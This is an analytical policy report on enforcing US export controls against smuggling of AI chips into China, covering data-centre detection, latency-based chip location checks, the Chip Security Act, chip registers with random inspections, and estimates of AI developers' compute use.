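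In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most specific estimate of how small a site must be to escape notice, about 10 MW or 10,000 H100e. They argue that a data centre of that size needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

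Their 10 MW threshold relies heavily on one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and a perfect detection rate above 10 MW doesn't show how many factories the classifier would wrongly flag. Some data centres above the threshold can also be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, which probably need more than 10 MW.

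Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out. The method also works less well when sites are small or dispersed. China's smuggled chips might need a gigawatt of power, and they would be much harder to find at 200 sites of 5 MW each than on one campus.

Electricity records might reveal some of these smaller sites, though researchers disagree about how many. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site drawing 100 kW would be lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Parshall is more optimistic, because a training run draws steady power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had demand anywhere near as steady as a training run's. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW,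 as much as 20 American homes. If the same share held for the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average over 25 kW, about 7,000 would need a closer look, which would be a lot of work but possible.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its meters recorded, and eventually cut annual theft by over 80%. An AI company that pays its bills would leave no such discrepancy, so investigators would have to rely on its steady demand.

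The company could disguise that demand by putting its chips behind the meter of a much larger electricity user, such as a factory. This works better for small clusters than for large ones. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW of power. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide a load of that size, all in heavily documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

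All of this requires access to the grid's data. An American agency could get it from American utilities, perhaps with a warrant. For chips smuggled into China, the agency would need Beijing's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

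## Location signals from the chips themselves

Satellite images and electricity records can lead investigators to a data centre but can't show which chips are inside. A chip that is running and online can supply its identity and a rough location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which gives the maximum distance between them. This can be done without sending an inspector, but the chip's owner has to let the messages through.

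O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that location checks could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. Export controls need some check of this kind because they depend on somebody being able to find out where a chip goes after its sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

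### Timing the answer

The method needs a trusted server, called a landmark, and a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip. The verifier keeps a matching public key on file. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip sends back a digital signature, which it makes from the number using its private key. The landmark records the arrival time and checks the signature against the public key. Only that chip's private key can produce a valid signature, so the check shows which chip answered. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

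The delay then sets a limit on distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 ms and processing takes almost no time, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back.

Subtracting too much processing time makes the distance limit too low. If the verifier allows 4 ms for signing, the limit falls to 600 km, but an owner who finds a way to sign in 1 ms could keep the chip 900 km away and still pass. A cautious verifier therefore subtracts only the shortest time the chip could need, or nothing at all. Assuming too slow a signal also makes the limit too low. Radio waves in air travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a chain of radio links could pass the 10 ms test from 1,500 km away. Few smugglers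 would build such a chain, but 1,500 km is the only limit that holds whatever equipment they use.

These limits are good enough for some places. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore times their replies. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so even a radio signal would take 13 ms to get there and back. A reply in less than 13 ms rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away, and a chip in Johor should easily reply that fast.

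Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need to receive the chip's response in less than 1 ms, and ordinary network equipment and indirect cable routes can add that much delay. Extra landmarks help because each response time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. But a single threshold for every country would be too loose for Hanoi or needlessly strict for Johor.

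### Why a slow answer proves little

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since anyone can delay a signal. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor takes 60 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, the cause might be a congested network, a firewall, a cable route through another country or a move to Shenzhen. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest result removes most of the delay from congestion, but not the delay from a permanently bad route.

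The same asymmetry lets smugglers avoid detection by landmarks close to China. A quick answer to a server in Hong Kong would show that a chip is nearby, but the owner can hold the answer back. The system can therefore sort chips into "confirmed" and "not confirmed" but can't list the ones in China, and an investigator still has to find out why the unconfirmed chips failed.

Location checks could produce many false leads. If a million exported chips took part and one in a hundred failed a location check for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. Chips in storage would add more, because a chip can't respond without power. Nvidia said it found Megaspeed's missing hardware in warehouses, but location checks could not have confirmed that until someone switched the chips on.

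Location checks would have been more useful in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers. Dummies have no key to sign with, so an inspector who required a signature from every chip on site would have exposed them at once.

A confirmed location shows only where the chip was at the moment of the test, so monthly tests could leave a smuggler weeks to ship it before anyone noticed. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor will pass every test even if a Chinese AI company is renting it over the internet.

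### Protecting the key

The location check works only if the private key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler can copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and its replies will arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Singapore. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra distance would lengthen the response time.

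The risk therefore depends heavily on how the smuggler gets the key. If each chip has a different key and extracting it means taking the chip apart in a laboratory, the attack may cost more than it is worth and may ruin the chip. If a software flaw lets someone copy keys over a network, the same attack could work on thousands of chips in an afternoon. Storing the key on a removable part of the server would be worse still, since the smuggler could leave that part behind in Singapore.

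O'Gara and colleagues say that location checks and similar mechanisms will need protection against remote and physical attacks, potentially by attackers with a state's resources. Ansari thinks absolute protection is the wrong standard and proposes hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, even if a determined government could eventually break it. This seems right for chip smuggling, because a forged location report looks like an honest one, while evidence of tampering gives someone a reason to visit. However, BIS has few people to make those visits.

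Stronger hardware would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that meters for counting a chip's calculations, a more ambitious idea than location checks, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Location checks could start sooner if they used security features that chips already have. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some hardware-based mechanisms may need only a software update.

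### A test on servers with false addresses

Researchers have used message delays to check the locations of servers whose owners had a reason to lie. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Zachary Weinberg and colleagues studied seven companies that rent out proxies, which are servers that make a customer appear to be in another country. The companies advertised locations in 222 countries and territories. The researchers timed messages between 2,269 of the proxies and computers at known locations, and combined the results with information about the networks. A third of the proxies were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been.

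Timing can expose false addresses on a large scale, but it left about a third of the cases unresolved. A system for AI chips could do better, because a government or company could put landmarks next to the main data-centre regions, and signatures would identify each chip. But it would also face opponents with more at stake than a proxy company, which risks annoying some customers if it cheats. A smuggler with $100 million worth of servers can afford to hire engineers to try to defeat the system.

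### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, the anti-smuggling software that Nvidia has deployed, might do part of this job, but Huang didn't explain how it works in his written testimony to senators.

It appears to have grown out of an optional monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. Customers who wanted the service would install an open-source program on their servers. The program would send readings such as power use, workload and errors to an Nvidia cloud service, where customers could look up their chips, grouped by site. Nvidia said the program could read data but not control the chips. Reuters reported at the time that the program could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in exchanging messages with Nvidia's servers.

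Optional software won't catch a smuggler directly, since nobody has to install it on stolen or diverted servers, but it could still help show which chips are unaccounted for. If a company buys 10,000 chips and only 2,000 ever appear in the service, Nvidia has a good reason to ask about the other 8,000. This works only if most honest customers take part. If half decline for privacy reasons, missing chips will be too common to be much evidence of smuggling.

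Huang promised to share information about smuggling with the US government, but did not say whether that included Fleet Intelligence data. If only Nvidia and its customers can see that data, the government has to rely on Nvidia's word about where the chips are. Nvidia's changing statements about Megaspeed show why officials might want their own access.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of verification compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an addition to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The details below follow the June text, which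 negotiators may have changed since.

The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Commerce Department names. It accepts four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
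- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timed messages from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware (the basic software built into a device);
- any other method or combination that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

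Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the Act isn't really the "chip tracking" law people often call it. Microsoft might satisfy it with statements about the data centres it runs in Malaysia, while a little-known local company might have to accept timed messages. A US company's statements count only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A server maker that has sold its machines to a buyer in Bangkok couldn't meet that condition.

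The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Deadline | What Commerce must or may do | Approximate date if the Act becomes law in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | publish draft rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | issue final rules and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
| 2 years | assess possible improvements, then repeat the assessment annually for three years | December 2028 |
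| up to 2 years after an assessment | require improved mechanisms, if it chooses to | December 2030, after the first assessment |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is far too slow. She writes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, not a year, to require the first mechanisms. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she reads the dates correctly, and smugglers can move many chips in a year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they moved 280,000 into China in 2025. She also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

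Some of the wording became weaker between March and June. The March text that Rehman quotes says the final rules must require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The June text says only that the rules "may include" this requirement. This matters because a failed location check is of little use if the government never hears about it. The March text also required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text ties them to whatever Commerce recommends in its own report.

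Commerce can also waive the requirements. To do so, it must find that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

The Act would do little to stop one known smuggling route. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so a front company in Florida could still buy chips as a domestic customer and secretly ship them abroad. An exporter already breaking the law might never add the required mechanism.

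By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a defence bill text released on 8 December contained new requirements for companies to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. An AI-written Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), says the negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, a separate measure on chip exports. A House committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

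### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

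Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But his account is easy to believe, because sending a random number to a chip and timing a signed answer is routine engineering, and Nvidia now says it has deployed anti-smuggling software of its own. "Infeasible" is also an odd word for a law that a company can satisfy with audits, which are slow and expensive but possible.

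The association's objection that the technology is "untested" is stronger. A system that works in a demonstration with cooperative customers may not work across millions of chips when a few owners are trying hard to defeat it. Nvidia's representatives may have meant only that they could build a system that works with cooperative customers, while the association was worried about being responsible for one that has to work at scale against determined owners. The June text partly addresses this concern. It requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and later assessments must estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale.

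### Backdoors and privacy

China's government has treated location checks as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20 chip. The regulator also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that adding them, or kill switches that shut a chip down remotely, would help hackers. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a year later Beijing criticised the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the US defence bill, calling it a threat to those supply chains.

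A timed signature doesn't need access to the customer's data or the ability to stop the chip, so it isn't a backdoor in itself. However, a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that the software does nothing else, and an American supplier that can update it could add functions later. This worry has some basis, since O'Gara and colleagues discuss combining location checks with "geolocking", which would stop chips from working in prohibited places.

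The Act's sponsors tried to answer this in the text, which says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (limits on where a chip will run), physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. This should reassure buyers somewhat, but a Chinese official would probably notice that not directing an agency to do something is weaker than forbidding it.

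Location checks raise privacy concerns for honest customers everywhere. Anyone who collects the responses from a company's chips learns roughly where its data centres are, how many chips are running and how fast that number is growing, which competitors would like to know. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could also expand government surveillance. One remedy would be to give officials only a pass or fail result for each chip, without the timings. The Act directs Commerce to be flexible where other countries' privacy or data laws are an obstacle.

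Supporters say that buyers would be worse off without location checks. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill, argued that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. O'Gara and colleagues similarly warned that without such checks the US might extend its controls to the countries that smugglers use. BIS did roughly that in November 2026, when it added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

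Location checks may not lead to looser rules. The June text asks Commerce for recommendations on relaxing the rules but doesn't require it to relax any. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need an extremely high level of confidence before rolling back controls. A data-centre company in Johor could therefore face location checks and still need a licence. For some supporters, looser rules aren't the main aim. Brian Mast, chairman of the committee that approved the bill, said the US needs confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

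### Chips already sold

The Act's main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it may not cover chips already in foreign data centres that stay there. Commerce would get a separate power to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, which might cover some of them. A software update could also add timed checks to older chip models that have a suitable key. Honest owners might install it, but people holding smuggled chips have a strong reason not to.

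Older chips will matter less as newer ones outnumber them. If sales of computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year and the rules took effect in December 2027, chips sold before then would make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power a year later and 16% after two years. In the meantime, a buyer who wants to avoid location checks can look for older stock, which might make those chips more attractive to smugglers.

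## Chip registers and physical inspections

Location checks work only on chips that are running and online. Inspectors can also check chips in a warehouse, but they need to know which chips should be there. They could look this up in a chip register, which would list each AI chip by its unique number, with its current owner and location. Owners would have to update the register whenever they sold, lost or destroyed a chip.

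Some of this information already exists. Manufacturers number each chip and know its first buyer. After that, many chips pass through a large distributor such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, then through smaller resellers around the world. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these show everything shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer holds now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but BIS does require data centres in one pre-approval programme to keep them and report twice a year.

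A register would record what happens to chips after the first sale. When a Blackwell system turned up in Shanghai as collateral for a loan, Gigabyte's records led to a customer in Malaysia. A register would have shown who bought the system from that customer, or that the customer still claimed to own it.

A chip register could also change who is responsible for diverted chips. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a reseller sells their chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, which would record who has been responsible for each chip and hold the latest holder responsible if it is diverted. Every company would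 then have a reason to get the next one's signature when it passes on a chip. This works less well if the latest holder is a shell company. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) reports that, according to US officials, the Chinese and Russian militaries can set one up in "mere days".

### Who would keep it, and how entries would follow a chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chip register that starts at the factory. Governments would monitor the few plants that can make advanced chips, to know how many exist. Each wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many unfinished chips) would then travel under guard to the plants that cut and package it, and if anything disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. Once a finished chip was sold and delivered, a directory would link its number to its owner, who would report any resale or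 damage. An international consortium would do the monitoring, because Shavit wants rival states to be able to check each other's AI training.

The American proposals are narrower because they aim only to enforce export controls. Schneider and his co-authors wanted sellers to register each sale with BIS and report second-hand sales and lost or destroyed chips. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) suggests collecting the data through a licence that BIS would normally grant, with reporting as a condition.

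Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a US register before the 2024 election, found that the first sale of each chip would be easy to record. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Later sales would be much harder to record, because American law has precedents for making American firms report transfers, but not for making a company in Bangkok report a sale to one in Hong Kong. The US would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that didn't comply. This gap is serious because diversion tends to happen in the later sales, while records of first sales mostly repeat what manufacturers already know.

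Two proposals from 2025 would make the register international so that it doesn't rely on American law. One of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), aims to let governments pause large training runs. Chipmakers would report production and sales to an international body, and each chip would have a cryptographic identity tied to its owner, location and declared use. Customs officers would seize unregistered chips.

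*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most extensive controls. Its draft treaty, led by the US and China, would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have to submit a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop owners from writing off working chips as scrap and selling them.

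That last rule would also be useful in a purely American register. Requiring both the buyer and the seller to confirm each transfer would help too, because otherwise a smuggler could name an innocent company as the new owner.

### How a few random checks can test a long list

A dishonest owner can keep a register entry up to date long after the chip has gone to China, so somebody has to check. Checking every chip would be impractical, but random samples work surprisingly well. If a share f of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them at random, then:

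chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Megaspeed is a good example, because Nvidia's auditors reportedly could not find 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, or 37%. With that share missing, 10 random checks would find a gap about 99% of the time. Smaller gaps take more checks:

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
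| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so if 1% are missing, 299 checks are enough whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. The total matters only if the inspector wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips. CNAS wanted a 90% chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips among 1 million exported ones, which takes 229 checks. Repeating the test every six months would take about 460 checks a year. Among 10 million chips, the same 10,000 would be 0.1%, so BIS would need about ten times as many checks.

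Random checks could also measure smuggling, which researchers now have to estimate from dealers' advertisements and court cases. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips, or roughly one in 15, into China in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, if all 7 million had been in a register, 500 random checks would have found about 33 missing and put the share smuggled between about 5% and 8.5%, with 90% confidence. Epoch AI's interval is proportionally much wider, with an upper bound more than five times the lower.

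Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as replacement after a fault. Technicians at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s each year for this reason. At that rate, if an owner failed to record a year's replacements, 299 checks would have a 74% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, even if nobody had smuggled any chips. Inspectors who find one chip missing therefore have reason to question the owner, and to investigate if several are missing from the same owner.

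### What can go wrong with the sample

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses from a complete list. If the owner supplies the list, it may leave out the chips that are gone, so the inspector should use sellers' records, though those can be incomplete too. By one account, Nvidia's count of its partners' sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low, and no sample from that count could have included the omitted chips. Inspectors should also choose chips from different servers. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so an inspector learns little more from checking all eight chips in one server than from checking one.

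Owners must also have little time to prepare for an inspection, so Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be random. She contrasts them with nuclear inspections, which include unannounced visits. The bill would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would be close to a register, but Rehman points out that the bill doesn't require this either.

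One way to inspect chips cheaply at short notice is to have owners send them to the inspector. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. At the rate CNAS proposed, an owner would have to send in one chip in 2,000 each year, while data centres already replace about nine in 2,000 because of faults. That comparison is based on A100s and H100s, and chips in the newer racks of 72 may be harder to remove.

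The deadline may be too long. CNAS assumes that getting a chip out of China in time would be impractical or easy to detect, but Shenzhen is only a few hours from Singapore by air. A smuggler with 10,000 chips in Shenzhen would get about five requests a year and could have someone carry each requested chip back and mail it from a local address. This would be much harder for a dealer who had already sold the chips to strangers, so mail-in checks are better at catching resale than at catching a front company that still controls its chips. Also requiring an immediate timed signature from the chip would make this kind of evasion harder.

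Finally, the inspector must be able to recognise a fake. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the dummy servers had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read stickers could have checked all 2,107 servers and found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against a list sent in advance, testing whether the equipment works, and looking for tampered labels. A signature from a running chip would be stronger evidence.

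Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake. An auditor can make it hard to use a recording by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, but AI can now generate fake video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective, and site visits and mail-in checks as highly effective.

### Checking what a chip has been doing

Shavit's inspectors would look for forbidden training runs as well as missing chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the AI model in its memory. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the saved fingerprints and look for physical tampering. The owner would then have to produce training records that explain each fingerprint.

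Inspectors need many more checks to catch a small training run than a large one. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimates that a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end would take 771 checks a year if the run used about 10²⁵ operations. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300, because ten H100s could complete it in a year and an inspector would rarely pick one of those ten.

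Shavit estimates that catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, which Shavit assumed was equivalent to about 30 million H100s. The actual stock was equivalent to about 20 million at the end of 2025 and has probably passed 30 million since. The system also needs chips that can reliably save these fingerprints and a way to prove that training records are genuine, which Shavit describes as an unsolved problem.

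### What BIS can do now

Actual inspections fall far short of these plans. According to CNAS, BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 to cover every kind of controlled product, and about nine-tenths of them took place after shipment. BIS had only two enforcement staff in China in July 2023, and in 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Schneider and colleagues reported that BIS analysts couldn't use US trade data to check where controlled goods were going, because the data used different product categories.

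BIS's budget was about $190 million in early 2025, based on a report in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* that the White House had withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the total. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its work.

The cost of a register looks modest by comparison. CNAS estimated $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000. The figures are close because most of the money would pay for 33 staff in either case, mostly in overseas trade offices. Three months earlier, Schneider and his co-authors had put the cost of 5,000 checks at under $5 million, so the estimates are rough. But even $11.8 million is about 6% of BIS's 2025 budget and less than 3% of its 2027 request.

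Inspections are probably limited more by the number of trained people in the right countries than by money. CNAS suggested a pilot for under $1 million that would use some of BIS's existing end-use checks. If the pilot made 460 checks a year, it would use almost half as many as BIS made in total in 2021, leaving far fewer for every other controlled product.

Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. They would need to be independent, because a supplier that audits its own large customer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, has a reason not to find problems. A register would also depend on companies reporting promptly and correctly. This may be difficult at the moment because, according to Powers (2026) in *Mind the Gap*, the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry.

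### The nuclear comparison

Most register proposals borrow from the IAEA, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each is a separate numbered object that is either present or missing. Plants process uranium as gas and powder, so the amounts going in and coming out never match exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. But chips are easier to move, have many more lawful owners, and can't be detected by radiation.

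The main danger of relying on declarations is missing what isn't declared, as happened in Iraq. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on inspecting facilities that states had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country. A chip register has the same weakness, because random checks of the register cannot find a chip that isn't in it. Inspectors would still need satellite images, customs data and informants to find undeclared sites. Shavit starts the count in the factory for the same reason, but a count that covered only TSMC's factories would still miss Huawei's newer chips.

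The IAEA also offers a precedent for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't sign a treaty led by the US and China. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear treaty, yet it allows IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the US.

### Objections from owners

Companies worry that inspections will expose trade secrets, since an inspector who walks through a data centre can see its design and size. Sending selected chips to a neutral site avoids this, and the owner can remove storage devices first. Checks on training are more intrusive. Shavit proposes that companies submit only hashes of their training records (short codes that reveal nothing about the records but change if anyone alters them). Companies would open the full records only on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. This might satisfy an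 AI company dealing with its own government, but two rival states would have trouble agreeing on which computers to trust.

Thieves, competitors and foreign militaries could use a stolen register to locate chips. This adds little risk for the largest data centres, which anyone can already find in satellite images, but the register would reveal much more about small sites and warehouses. Governments have managed similar secrets before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the US and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement. An intruder who could change entries might do more harm than one who only read them, for instance by marking smuggled chips as destroyed. Random checks wouldn't catch this, because inspectors don't ask to see chips listed as destroyed, so the register would need separate evidence of destruction.

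Some owners also fear what a government would do with the list. Convergence Analysis argues that a register restricts nobody by itself and so wouldn't slow innovation, but concedes that it would make later restrictions easier, such as limits on how much computing power an organisation may have. The concern has some basis, since Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft treaty that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property in return for compensation, to bring chips into monitored facilities. Foreign governments might object even to the register, since their companies would be reporting private sales to Washington.

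Exempting small owners would protect most individuals. CNAS suggests leaving out purchases of eight chips or fewer, and the treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about $500,000 worth of hardware. Smugglers could abuse an exemption by splitting orders, but to collect 10,000 chips at eight per buyer, they would have to recruit and pay 1,250 buyers and keep them quiet.

Chips already sold are the hardest to register. Shavit worried in 2023 about hundreds of thousands of untracked chips, and there are now many millions. BIS could start with sales records from chip manufacturers and server makers, then ask each buyer to account for its chips. Honest companies could mostly do so from their inventories. Someone holding a smuggled server in Shenzhen would not register it, but the last lawful buyer would have to say where it went.

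## Who uses the chips: cloud customers, military buyers and AI developers

A register would list each chip's owner, who is often not its user. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than all Chinese companies combined lawfully owned, but cloud companies such as Microsoft owned nearly all of it. Judging the risk of misuse requires knowing who uses the chips, and there is much less evidence about users than about sales.

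### What five AI developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large developers had for research, training and running their models:

| Developer | Used at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Who owned the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
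| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, which owned 4.98 million in total |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly Meta, which owned 2.31 million in total |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own parent company |

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how many chips the company runs. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so 1.9 GW could run 1.3 million of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell models, needs 2.09 kW but is 2.53 times as fast, so the same power could run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI uses both generations, and Epoch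 AI assumes that it added chips each year in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing can be used to check the estimate based on power. The company spent $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at typical rental prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 H100e based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

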